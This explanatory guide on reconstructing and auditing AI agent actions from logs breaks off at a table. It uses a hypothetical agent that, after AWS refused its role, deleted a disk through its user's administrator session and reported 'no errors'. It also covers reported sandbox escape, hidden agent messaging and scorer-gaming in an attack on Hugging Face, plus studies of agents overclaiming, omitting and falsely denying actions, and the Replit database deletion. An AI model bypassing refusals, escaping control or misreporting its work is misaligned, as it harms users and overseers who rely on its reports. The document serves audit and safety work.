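An audit may start from an alarm or a missing disk. To find out what happened, the auditor has to combine several logs into one timeline, because each covers only part of the run. Suppose that on 14 September, Dana's agent works through three disks in the test project: vol-EXAMPLE1, vol-EXAMPLE2 and vol-EXAMPLE3 (disks 1, 2 and 3). The harness runs on Dana's laptop, the agent has the role disk-cleaner, and people approve deletions in a ticket system. The next morning all three disks are gone, and a colleague wants to know who deleted disk 3.

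### Setting the scope and saving the logs

The auditor begins by choosing the period and the principals to search for. The period should start well before the first deletion, because the agent read the disks' tags earlier and may have used a credential that somebody obtained hours before. It should also extend past the agent's last message, because a deletion can take minutes to finish and a script that the agent left behind can run that night. Here the auditor searches all of 14 September.

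The auditor starts with the most obvious principal, disk-cleaner, in the session run-42. A search for that session finds no successful deletion of disk 3, so the auditor also searches for every entry that contains one of the three disk identifiers, whoever the caller was. This search finds a deletion of disk 3 by a role named project-admin. The auditor adds that role to the list and looks for the AssumeRole entry that opened its session. Dana's own login opened that session at 09:10.

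Before analysing anything, the auditor copies the logs, starting with those that will disappear soonest. The agent record usually comes first, because a team may keep it for only a week or two and it sits on a laptop where the agent may still be able to change it. The ticket history comes next, since people can edit comments, and then the CloudTrail files. The auditor keeps the originals where nobody can alter them, works on copies, and notes who made each copy and when. If the agent is still running, somebody should stop it and revoke its credentials, but shouldn't reinstall the laptop's operating system, which would destroy any files the agent left there.

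### Putting the logs on one clock

The laptop's clock may be wrong. To measure the error, the auditor looks for events that appear in two logs. The harness logged the successful result for disk 1 at 10:31:27, and the CloudTrail entry with the same request identifier is stamped 10:32:07. The harness also logged posting a request for approval at 10:30:20, and the ticket system dated that post 10:31:00. The laptop is 40 seconds behind in both pairs, so the auditor adds 40 seconds to every time in the agent record. A third pair from the end of the run shows the same difference, so the clock didn't drift noticeably in between.

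The correction changes the order of events. Dana approved the deletion of disks 1 and 2 at 10:31:50 by the ticket system's clock. By the laptop's uncorrected clock, the agent had deleted disk 1 by 10:31:27, which is 23 seconds before she approved it. The corrected time is 10:32:07, which is 17 seconds after her approval.

Responses take time to travel, so a correction of this kind is accurate to about a second. If two events are closer together than that, the auditor should treat their order as unknown unless one caused the other. If two logs differ by a whole number of hours, one usually uses local time and the other uses UTC, the international standard time.

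### Matching entries and grouping retries

After aligning the times, the auditor matches entries in the agent record to entries in CloudTrail. A correlation identifier is the best basis for a match. This harness keeps the services' full responses, so the request identifiers for the deletion of disk 1 and two of the failed calls appear in both logs.

The agent's first request to delete disk 2 has no identifier in the agent record, because the harness stopped waiting before a response arrived. The auditor has to match it by time, target and parameters instead. The harness sent the request at 10:32:20 and stopped waiting at 10:32:30. The only matching entry in CloudTrail is a deletion of disk 2 by the session run-42 at 10:32:32. This method works well for deletions, because a disk can only be deleted once, but badly for requests such as reads of a popular file, where fifty entries in the same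 minute might fit equally well.

The auditor next groups retries. The agent made two requests to delete disk 2 fifteen seconds apart, with the same session and parameters, and the second followed a timeout. The auditor counts them as one attempt but keeps both entries. The two requests to delete disk 3 are separate attempts, because AWS refused the first and the second came under a different role. A harness can repeat a call automatically after a timeout, but somebody or something had to choose to change roles.

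The auditor can now assign each action an outcome, using both logs and the later state of the disks. The table gives all times on AWS's clock.

| Time | Agent record | CloudTrail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30:40 | Lists the disks; all three have the tag "test" | Read by disk-cleaner, no error, tags not included | Read succeeded |
| 10:31:50 | Receives Dana's approval for disks 1 and 2 | No entry | Approval, also in the ticket |
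| 10:32:07 | Deletes disk 1; success | Deletion by disk-cleaner, no error, same request identifier | Disk 1 deleted |
| 10:32:20 to 10:32:32 | Tries to delete disk 2; times out at 10:32:30 | Deletion by disk-cleaner at 10:32:32, no error | Disk 2 deleted |
| 10:32:35 | Tries disk 2 again; "not found" | "Not found", same request identifier | No effect |
| 10:33:02 | Tries to delete disk 3; refused | UnauthorizedOperation, same request identifier | Refused |
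| 10:36:05 | Runs a script that names disk 3 and project-admin; it prints "done" | Deletion by project-admin, no error | Disk 3 deleted |
| 10:40:00 | Lists the disks; none of the three appears | Read by disk-cleaner, no error | All three gone |

An auditor with only one of the logs would have reached different conclusions about disks 2 and 3.

| Disk | Agent record alone | CloudTrail alone | Both logs |
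|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent deleted it | A caller with the role disk-cleaner deleted it | The agent deleted it |
| 2 | It disappeared after 10:30:40, and either the agent or somebody else deleted it | disk-cleaner deleted it, then pointlessly tried again | The agent deleted it, then retried because it had seen only a timeout |
| 3 | AWS refused, and a script then printed "done" | An administrator deleted it after AWS had refused disk-cleaner | The agent's script very probably deleted it, using Dana's session |

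### Gaps and inferences

The agent record has no entries between 10:33:02 and 10:36:03, when the script started. The model may have spent three minutes on a long response, or the harness may have lost some entries. The auditor writes "no entries" in the timeline for that period, because "no activity" would be a guess. The logs also contain no approval for disk 3. The ticket covers disks 1 and 2, but Dana could have approved disk 3 aloud.

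The match for disk 3 is also an inference, because the script printed no request identifier. The script's text contains the disk's identifier and the role's name. The CloudTrail entry falls within the four seconds the script ran, from 10:36:03 to 10:36:07, and has the same network address as the agent's other calls. Dana uses the same laptop and role, so she could have typed a deletion in those four seconds, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and the script's own request should then have left a second entry.

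A timeline should therefore label each statement by the kind of support it has. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses four labels. "Confirmed" means that named evidence supports the claim, and "assessed" means that the claim is a named source's interpretation of the evidence. "Unknown" marks a question investigators haven't answered, and "corrected" marks a claim that a later, dated statement has changed. In the disk case, it is confirmed that project-admin deleted disk 3, assessed that the agent's script sent the request, and unknown whether anyone approved it. Whether the agent broke its rule is a further judgement. The agent's closing report is also a claim and should be compared with the timeline.

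### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face required the same work on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out, took over a machine at another company, and used it to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face had to start reconstructing the attack before it knew whose agents they were.

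According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company noticed the attack when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company later published a technical timeline, which noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to that summary, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but Hugging Face rated their severity too low, and nobody put them together while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, the third day that agents were inside its systems, and has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

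The best evidence came from the outside machine that the agents used as their base. Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while shutting down the attack. They then worked out which commands the logs contained and matched them to records from the company's platform, mainly those of its API and the machines that process datasets. According to the summary of the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

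The count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It had only some of the logs from the outside machine and decoded most, but not all, of the agents' encoded data. noze reports that an ordinary text search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, and that Hugging Face found four times as many after it rebuilt the agents' encoding key. A less persistent investigator could easily have missed the others, which had been in the logs from the start. Both figures appear to count only secrets that the company eventually found, so they can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

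Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud API call as a dry run. Dry runs on AWS always return errors, so an error count from a log like this mixes tests with failed real attempts unless the auditor separates them. The number of failures is also a poor measure of the damage. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but agents still read one object that contained 136 keys.

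### How long the attack lasted

Hugging Face's first disclosure described movement through its systems "over a weekend". Its technical timeline then gave the duration as "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. A later correction distinguished that period from the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days (4 days, 11 hours and 46 minutes between the first and last recovered actions).

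Both durations are right, but they cover different periods. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for two and a half days, which matters for estimating what they could have reached. An auditor who searched only that period would miss 9 and 10 July, when the agents were setting up their outside base and looking for a way in. Those two days account for 4,914 of the recovered actions, or 28%, by noze's daily figures.

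OpenAI's records support the shorter figure. Its technical report dates the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

### The view from OpenAI

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's own investigation began two days later, when a security tool flagged unusual API calls concerning identities and permissions. The calls used roles belonging to Artifactory, the internal software store from which OpenAI's test agents could install packages. Nobody had yet connected the alert with Hugging Face.

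OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their findings on 20 July. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The two companies' logs shared no request identifier, so the link between them rested on the credentials, the server name and the account. Each could have had an innocent explanation, since credentials leak and many people may use one account, but together they left little doubt about the connection.

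The alert concerned the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. That attack had ended six days before the alert. Without the later activity, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out that its agents were responsible for the attack. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store.

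OpenAI also invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and a copy of a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

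From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face's summary refers to a single agent. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Hugging Face would have found it hard to tell hundreds of agents apart when they were sharing tools and stolen credentials through one outside machine.

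The researchers' clock problem was harder than the one in the disk example because their transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They estimated those times and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To measure how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board when counted by author, and a bit over 90% when counted by action, because many transcripts lacked short stretches. If the second figure rests on the 100 messages alone, it could be off by about six percentage points either way. An auditor can use the same check wherever two logs cover the same actions, though it can't detect actions missing from both.

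The copy of the board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way but can't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked tool calls as experiments, all of them small and easy to spot.

### Where the two sides differ

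The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool it. Hugging Face had the agents' commands and the data they took, including five datasets apparently linked to tests of this kind, so it was reasonable to infer that they were after the answers. The transcripts give Wijk and colleagues better evidence of the motive, although a model's written reasoning does not prove why it acted.

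Accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's source code also seem to conflict. noze reports that a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change), and that the branch was later gone without having been merged. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped. That narrower statement is compatible with OpenAI's account, so noze's summary probably dropped a qualification. Someone who checked only the repository's current state would see no trace of the branch, just as a list of existing disks no longer includes disk 3.

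One difference in timing remains unexplained. Hugging Face's first recovered command with full administrator rights on the outside machine is from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events says code first ran there at 08:30 and administrator access was first confirmed at 11:34. OpenAI may have no record of the earlier commands. The earlier time is more likely to be right because Hugging Face took its log from the machine itself, but a clock error or a wrongly described event is also possible.

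### Warning signs before the attack

OpenAI's technical report describes several times when staff had seen parts of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
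- On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found accounts and software that agents had installed with administrator rights. They took the server offline, kept its storage and built a new one. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

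The next day, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. The June responders had the logs, and their reading of them was correct but limited. The failure was in the decision that followed, so better reconstruction alone would not have prevented the attack.

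Status codes would have helped only a little. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server returned HTTP 400, and early on 8 July an attempt succeeded. A search for refusals followed by a success, like the one that finds disk 3, might have found this. But the agents were writing their messages into folder names, so the first message on the new board returned 201, the ordinary code for creating something, and would not have appeared in any count of errors.

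OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues only briefly discuss the agents' activity from 26 June onwards before turning to the attack, and their scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's investigation. The public account of the warning signs therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's report.

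### Language models as log readers

Both investigations used language models to read the logs, mainly because people could not have done it in time. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 events to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Wijk and colleagues had far more text, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million. The researchers used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free, and think the job would have been infeasible in the time available without models.

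Hugging Face lost time at the start because the commercial models it tried refused to help. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. An organisation that expects to investigate agents should test a model for this work beforehand, with realistic logs.

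Using agents made the analysis faster but introduced errors. Wijk and colleagues report that one of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data in a draft figure, which they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, so the researchers could check only part of it. They expect other errors remain, and think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of those they found.

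The models also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a misleadingly harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have overstated the concern because the attacker had "approval" from other agents on the message board. An auditor of the disk run could face the same problem if a model read the agent's explanation for switching roles and described the switch as an approved workaround.

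Wijk and colleagues ran their analysis agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no specific case of the model misleading them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out. Using an unrelated model for at least part of the reading would reduce this risk. Text inside the logs could also mislead a model that reads them. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes printed output meant to mislead an automated grader.

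The most useful safeguard is to make the model cite entry identifiers for every finding. An ordinary program can then check that each entry exists and that its time, principal, target and outcome match what the model wrote. For example, a model could report that Dana approved the deletion of disk 3 at 10:34. The claim would sound plausible because she had approved the other two deletions, but no log entry would support it. A model could also misread a real entry, such as by taking the "not found" entry for disk 2 to mean that the disk had never existed, so a person still has to read the entries cited for any finding that matters.

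Checking citations can't reveal what the model left out, so the auditor can also have a program confirm that every log entry belongs to a group in the timeline and compare the model's totals with counts made by ordinary code. If a person checks a random sample of 300 out of 17,600 classified actions and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. That could still leave up to 176 wrong entries, and one of them could be the deletion in dispute. The auditor should therefore review every successful change to an important resource, and sample only the reads and failures.

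## Comparing the agent's report with the log

Dana's agent ended its run with the message "Deleted three unused test disks, no errors." Dana may have read nothing else about the run. An auditor who has built the timeline can check this message against it. The auditor should split the message into separate claims, because one sentence can contain a true claim, a false one and one that nobody can check.

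### Action, outcome and restraint

In a claim of action, the agent reports doing something ("I deleted disk 1"). In a claim of outcome, it describes the state of the system afterwards ("the application still works"). In a claim of restraint, it reports not doing something ("I did not touch production"). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, classified about 20,500 claims from coding agents' closing reports and found that 62.7% were claims of action, 32.0% of outcome and 5.3% of restraint.

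Claims that the agent did something are usually the easiest to check. If the agent says it deleted a disk, CloudTrail should show a call to delete that disk, without an error, under a principal the agent was using. Once the log files have arrived, a missing entry is good evidence against the claim. Claims about commands run inside a virtual machine have to be checked against the agent record or a host-level record.

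Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give examples of claims that failed this check. One agent reported "Created PR #117" (a pull request), but its log contained only file reads and calls that inspected an automated build. Another reported "All tests pass", but every command in its session was a text search through the test files. The tests might have passed if somebody had run them, but the agent had no basis for its claim.

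The auditor sometimes needs the content of a response as well as its status code. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of constructed and reconstructed agent runs, distinguishes two errors that can look alike in a report. In one example, an email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that it sent the email. The error code alone shows that the agent's claim is false. In another, a hotel lookup fails and the agent supplies a street address anyway. The error code shows that this lookup didn't provide the address, but the auditor has to read the earlier tool results to find out whether the agent got it somewhere else.

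### The report on the three disks

The table checks each part of the message from Dana's agent.

| Part of the message | What the auditor checks | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deleted three disks" | An action | Three deletions without errors in CloudTrail, two by disk-cleaner and one by project-admin | True for disks 1 and 2, very probably true for disk 3 |
| "test" | The disks' state before deletion | The tags in the agent's listing at 10:30:40 | Supported, but only by the agent record |
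| "unused" | The disks' state before deletion | AWS deletes only detached disks, and the timeline has no request to detach these | No machine was using them; whether anyone needed the data is unknown |
| "no errors" | The absence of an event | A timeout, a "not found" and a refusal | False |

Dana could defend "no errors" as meaning that none remained at the end. That is reasonable for disk 2, where the timeout and the "not found" did no harm, but not for disk 3. The agent very probably deleted disk 3 through Dana's administrator session after AWS had refused the request from the agent's own role. That refusal was the most important event in the run, and Dana had no reason to look for it after reading the agent's message.

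The message also leaves out the change of role and the missing approval. Removing "no errors" would make it more accurate but not much more useful. A better report would still have been short, and Dana could have acted on it immediately: "I deleted three disks tagged test. AWS denied my role's request to delete vol-EXAMPLE3, so I used your project-admin session. I have no recorded approval for that disk."

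### Outcomes need a test of the system

A log entry for an accepted request doesn't show that the intended result followed. To check whether the disks are gone, the auditor should list them again, because the list the agent got at 10:40 exists only in the agent record. To check a claim that the test project still works, somebody has to start its programs and try them.

An agent can also test the wrong thing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The agent had run a health check, but on an older version. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and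 the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An auditor checking a deployment claim should therefore compare the version in the health check with the version the agent reported deploying.

Yang, He and colleagues classified 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated its success, often alongside real edits and passing tests. In the rest, it misreported an observation, credited evidence to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation. Users are more likely to challenge a fix that visibly fails than a miscounted file, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

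The auditor also has to check the log for changes made between the agent's report and the test. If a colleague restored a disk from a snapshot during that time, the disk's presence doesn't refute the agent's claim to have deleted it.

Benchmarks can test outcomes on a larger scale because a program checks the final state of every task. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark to compare two agents' completion claims on the same 361 desktop tasks.

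| | Agent using qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of completion | 64 | 118 |
| Share of completion claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's completion claims were more likely to be true, but it still claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the work but removed the willingness to report trouble. Their comparison can't establish that, because the agents differed in their harness as well as their model. The stronger agent also had a separate stage that correctly refused 20 impossible tasks before starting them.

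The 142 admissions also call for caution, because many of the weaker agent's admissions may mean only that it ran out of steps, not that it judged the task to have failed. That agent made no completion claim in 147 runs, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit.

The stronger agent's claims to have completed a task were right 88% of the time in runs of up to ten steps, but 41% of the time in runs of more than fifty. An auditor who can test only some outcomes should probably begin with the longest runs.

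### Restraint needs a complete log

A single log entry can refute "I did not touch production", but to confirm it, the auditor has to search every production account and region for activity by any principal the agent could have used. In the disk example, those principals include project-admin. The search also needs data events, which CloudTrail leaves out by default.

When an agent claimed to have left a target alone, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted the claim as supported if no entry in the harness's log involved that target. This rule is sensible for sorting thousands of claims, but an audit of a disputed action needs more evidence, because a script can act on a target that its command doesn't name, and the harness may have failed to log an action.

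Permissions can provide better evidence than a search of the log. If none of the principals available to the agent had access to production that day, the agent couldn't have changed anything there through the cloud's interfaces. If any of them did, the auditor can still make a statement that is narrower than the agent's claim but supported by the log, such as "CloudTrail contains no changes to production by disk-cleaner or project-admin on 14 September."

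*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can wrongly deny an action. Python programs load shared code from files called modules, and Python may look for them in the current folder before its own library. The researchers put a file in the agent's folder with the same name as a standard module. When a program loaded the module, the planted file wrote a harmless marker to the disk, then passed control to the real module. The task continued normally, and the agent's command looked like any other Python command.

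In one study, 15 models each did a simple data-processing task three times under each of two versions of the set-up. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the relevant files. The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials, and the agent mentioned the problem in only 13 of those 62 final reports. Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the records showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. The agent with 19 executions used glm-5.3. Six trials per model are too few to establish which models make more false denials.

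Checking the folder afterwards would not have reliably shown whether the planted code had run. In six of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted the marker, and in four it had overwritten it. In another trial, the planted code never ran, but the agent saved its own report under the marker's name. The outside monitor recorded the file's history as well as its final state, so the researchers could tell these cases apart.

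### Omissions and false statements

An agent's report, like any summary, leaves things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents, and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims.

The 9.4% figure is low partly because of how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted. They matched each claim to at most one action, so "deleted three disks" would count as a reference to one deletion. A report with four claims could therefore cover at most four of 59 actions, or 6.8%, however accurate it was. The figure shows that reports are much shorter than logs, but not that agents concealed the other nine-tenths of their work.

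An unusually brief report is a weak warning sign. When the developer later had to change the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did. More worryingly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that in the 2,327 sessions with a usable plan, log and report, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of its actions. They compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this tendency doesn't prove that any particular report was false. An auditor should still check whether the agent carried out each step of its plan before accepting a report that repeats it.

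An omission is misleading if the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision. Dana needs to know that the agent used her administrator session, but not how many times it listed the disks.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted omissions and false statements separately. They asked agents built on 12 different models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. The tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a go/no-go decision on a software release. The researchers also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files failed to answer part of the request.

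The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. By this generous standard, the agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. Among those incomplete reviews:

- 52.8% ended with a false claim of a complete review
- 27.5% ended with a report that didn't disclose the gap
- 19.6% ended with an admission that the review was incomplete

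The split between false claims and omissions varied greatly between models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and never left the gap unmentioned. A test that counted only false claims would make Grok-4.6 look far more reliable. With omissions included, Grok-4.6 misled the reader more often, in 75.6% of incomplete runs against 59.0% for Claude Opus 5.

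Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the other files.

These rates don't apply to ordinary tasks, because Smyth and colleagues used large and demanding collections after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested whether splitting the work among several agents helped. In 600 runs without helpers, 342 reviews were incomplete, and 80.7% of those misled the reader. In 600 runs with helpers, 195 were incomplete, and 93.8% of those misled the reader. As Smyth and colleagues conclude, splitting the work didn't make the agents more honest about incomplete reviews, but the number of misleading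 reports fell from about 276 to 183 because more of the reviews were complete.

A log of file reads also can't confirm that an agent checked what it read, only that it opened the file. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs the model approved it, restated the faulty step in a corrected form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Someone would have to read the proof to find out whether the approval was right.

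### How common inaccurate reports are in real work

Yang, He and colleagues provide the most direct estimate from everyday use. They examined 435 reports, each from a different SWE-chat session, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or it went beyond what the agent's records established, so some of these claims may have been true. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and company teams with stricter testing may get different results.

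Correcting such a claim took time. In a separate set of 286 cases where a user challenged a report, the follow-up took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded activity. The mean was 12.7 minutes because some cases took much longer. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, as well as errors that nobody noticed.

A company could use a language model to check every report before a person reads it. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector's instructions covered particular kinds of error, such as evidence from another version of the software, which probably explains some of the improvement.

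Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much worse results with an older, smaller model. The model judged 67% of 99 sampled claims to be supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A team that uses a model for this work should have a person check a sample of the claims it accepts as well as the ones it flags. Both methods relied on the harness's records, so neither could detect entries that the harness had left out or recorded incorrectly.

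### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

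A database log could have confirmed the agent's admission that it had deleted the database. Its claim that a rollback would not work was about what the system could still do, so the quickest check was to try one. If Lemkin had accepted that claim, he might have rebuilt data that he could have restored.

When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the database, the agent replied that it had "panicked". A log could show which command the agent ran and what result it had just received, but not whether anything like panic caused the command. The model wrote its explanation afterwards, in answer to Lemkin's question, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

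### Whether to keep the agent's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and a harness can save this text if the model's provider makes it available. The text may explain actions that the logs only record. In the disk example, the agent record is empty for the three minutes between the refused request to delete disk 3 and the script that used project-admin. Reasoning from that period might show that the agent had looked for a way around the refusal, or that it had mistaken project-admin for the role it was supposed to use. The company would need a different remedy in each case.

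An agent's reasoning can also contain warnings that its final report lacks. In the trials by Yang, Lu and colleagues, agents expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 runs where the planted code executed. Only 13 final reports mentioned the problem, so in at least 33 runs the agent expressed some awareness of the risk but left it out of its report. Without the text the agents wrote during the runs, the researchers couldn't have distinguished these agents from ones that had noticed nothing.

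Kumar and colleagues found something similar with their stronger agent. Its reasoning contained phrases that suggested difficulty or a change of approach in 59 of 71 failed runs, compared with 131 of 290 successful runs. In one failed run, the agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," and later declared the task done. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, which gave such phrases more chances to appear, so one such phrase is only weak evidence of failure.

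The main objection to relying on an agent's reasoning is that it can be wrong about the agent's behaviour. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. In a simpler example from the planted-module trials, an agent using qwen3.8-max wrote that it should not run the suspicious file, then used a library that loaded the file automatically. An auditor who took the stated intention as evidence of what happened would have wrongly recorded that the file did not run.

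Missing reasoning is even weaker evidence, because models differ in how much of it they reveal, and an agent that wrote nothing about a risk may still have detected it. The saved text can also be very short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separately recorded reasoning in only 670 of 5,851 sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that the logs contained summaries. A company that plans to use reasoning in audits should check what its harness saves.

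An agent's reasoning may also become less informative if developers train agents to avoid setting off alarms. Kumar and colleagues warn developers not to train an agent against its own monitor, because the agent could learn to avoid the phrases that the monitor flags. The auditor would then lose a useful source of warnings, even though the final report might look the same.

On balance, companies should keep the agent's reasoning, at least for runs that can change or delete important resources, and protect it as carefully as the rest of the agent record. The auditor should treat the reasoning as further claims by the agent. If the agent had written "The ticket approves all three disks" before running the script, the statement would be false, because the ticket covers only disks 1 and 2, and it couldn't replace Dana's approval. It would still suggest that the agent had misread the ticket, and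 the auditor could check what text the harness had given the agent.

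## When a log can be trusted

The harness wrote the agent record of Dana's run to a file on her laptop, and the harness is part of the system under audit. To rely on that file, an auditor needs evidence of its integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. Completeness means that every relevant action has an entry, which integrity alone does not guarantee.

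### A hash chain with three entries

The usual way to protect integrity is a hash chain. The hash of each entry covers the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that turns an entry into its hash, or fingerprint. Suppose Dana's harness had kept its record in this way. With shortened, invented hashes, three of its entries might look like this:

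| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
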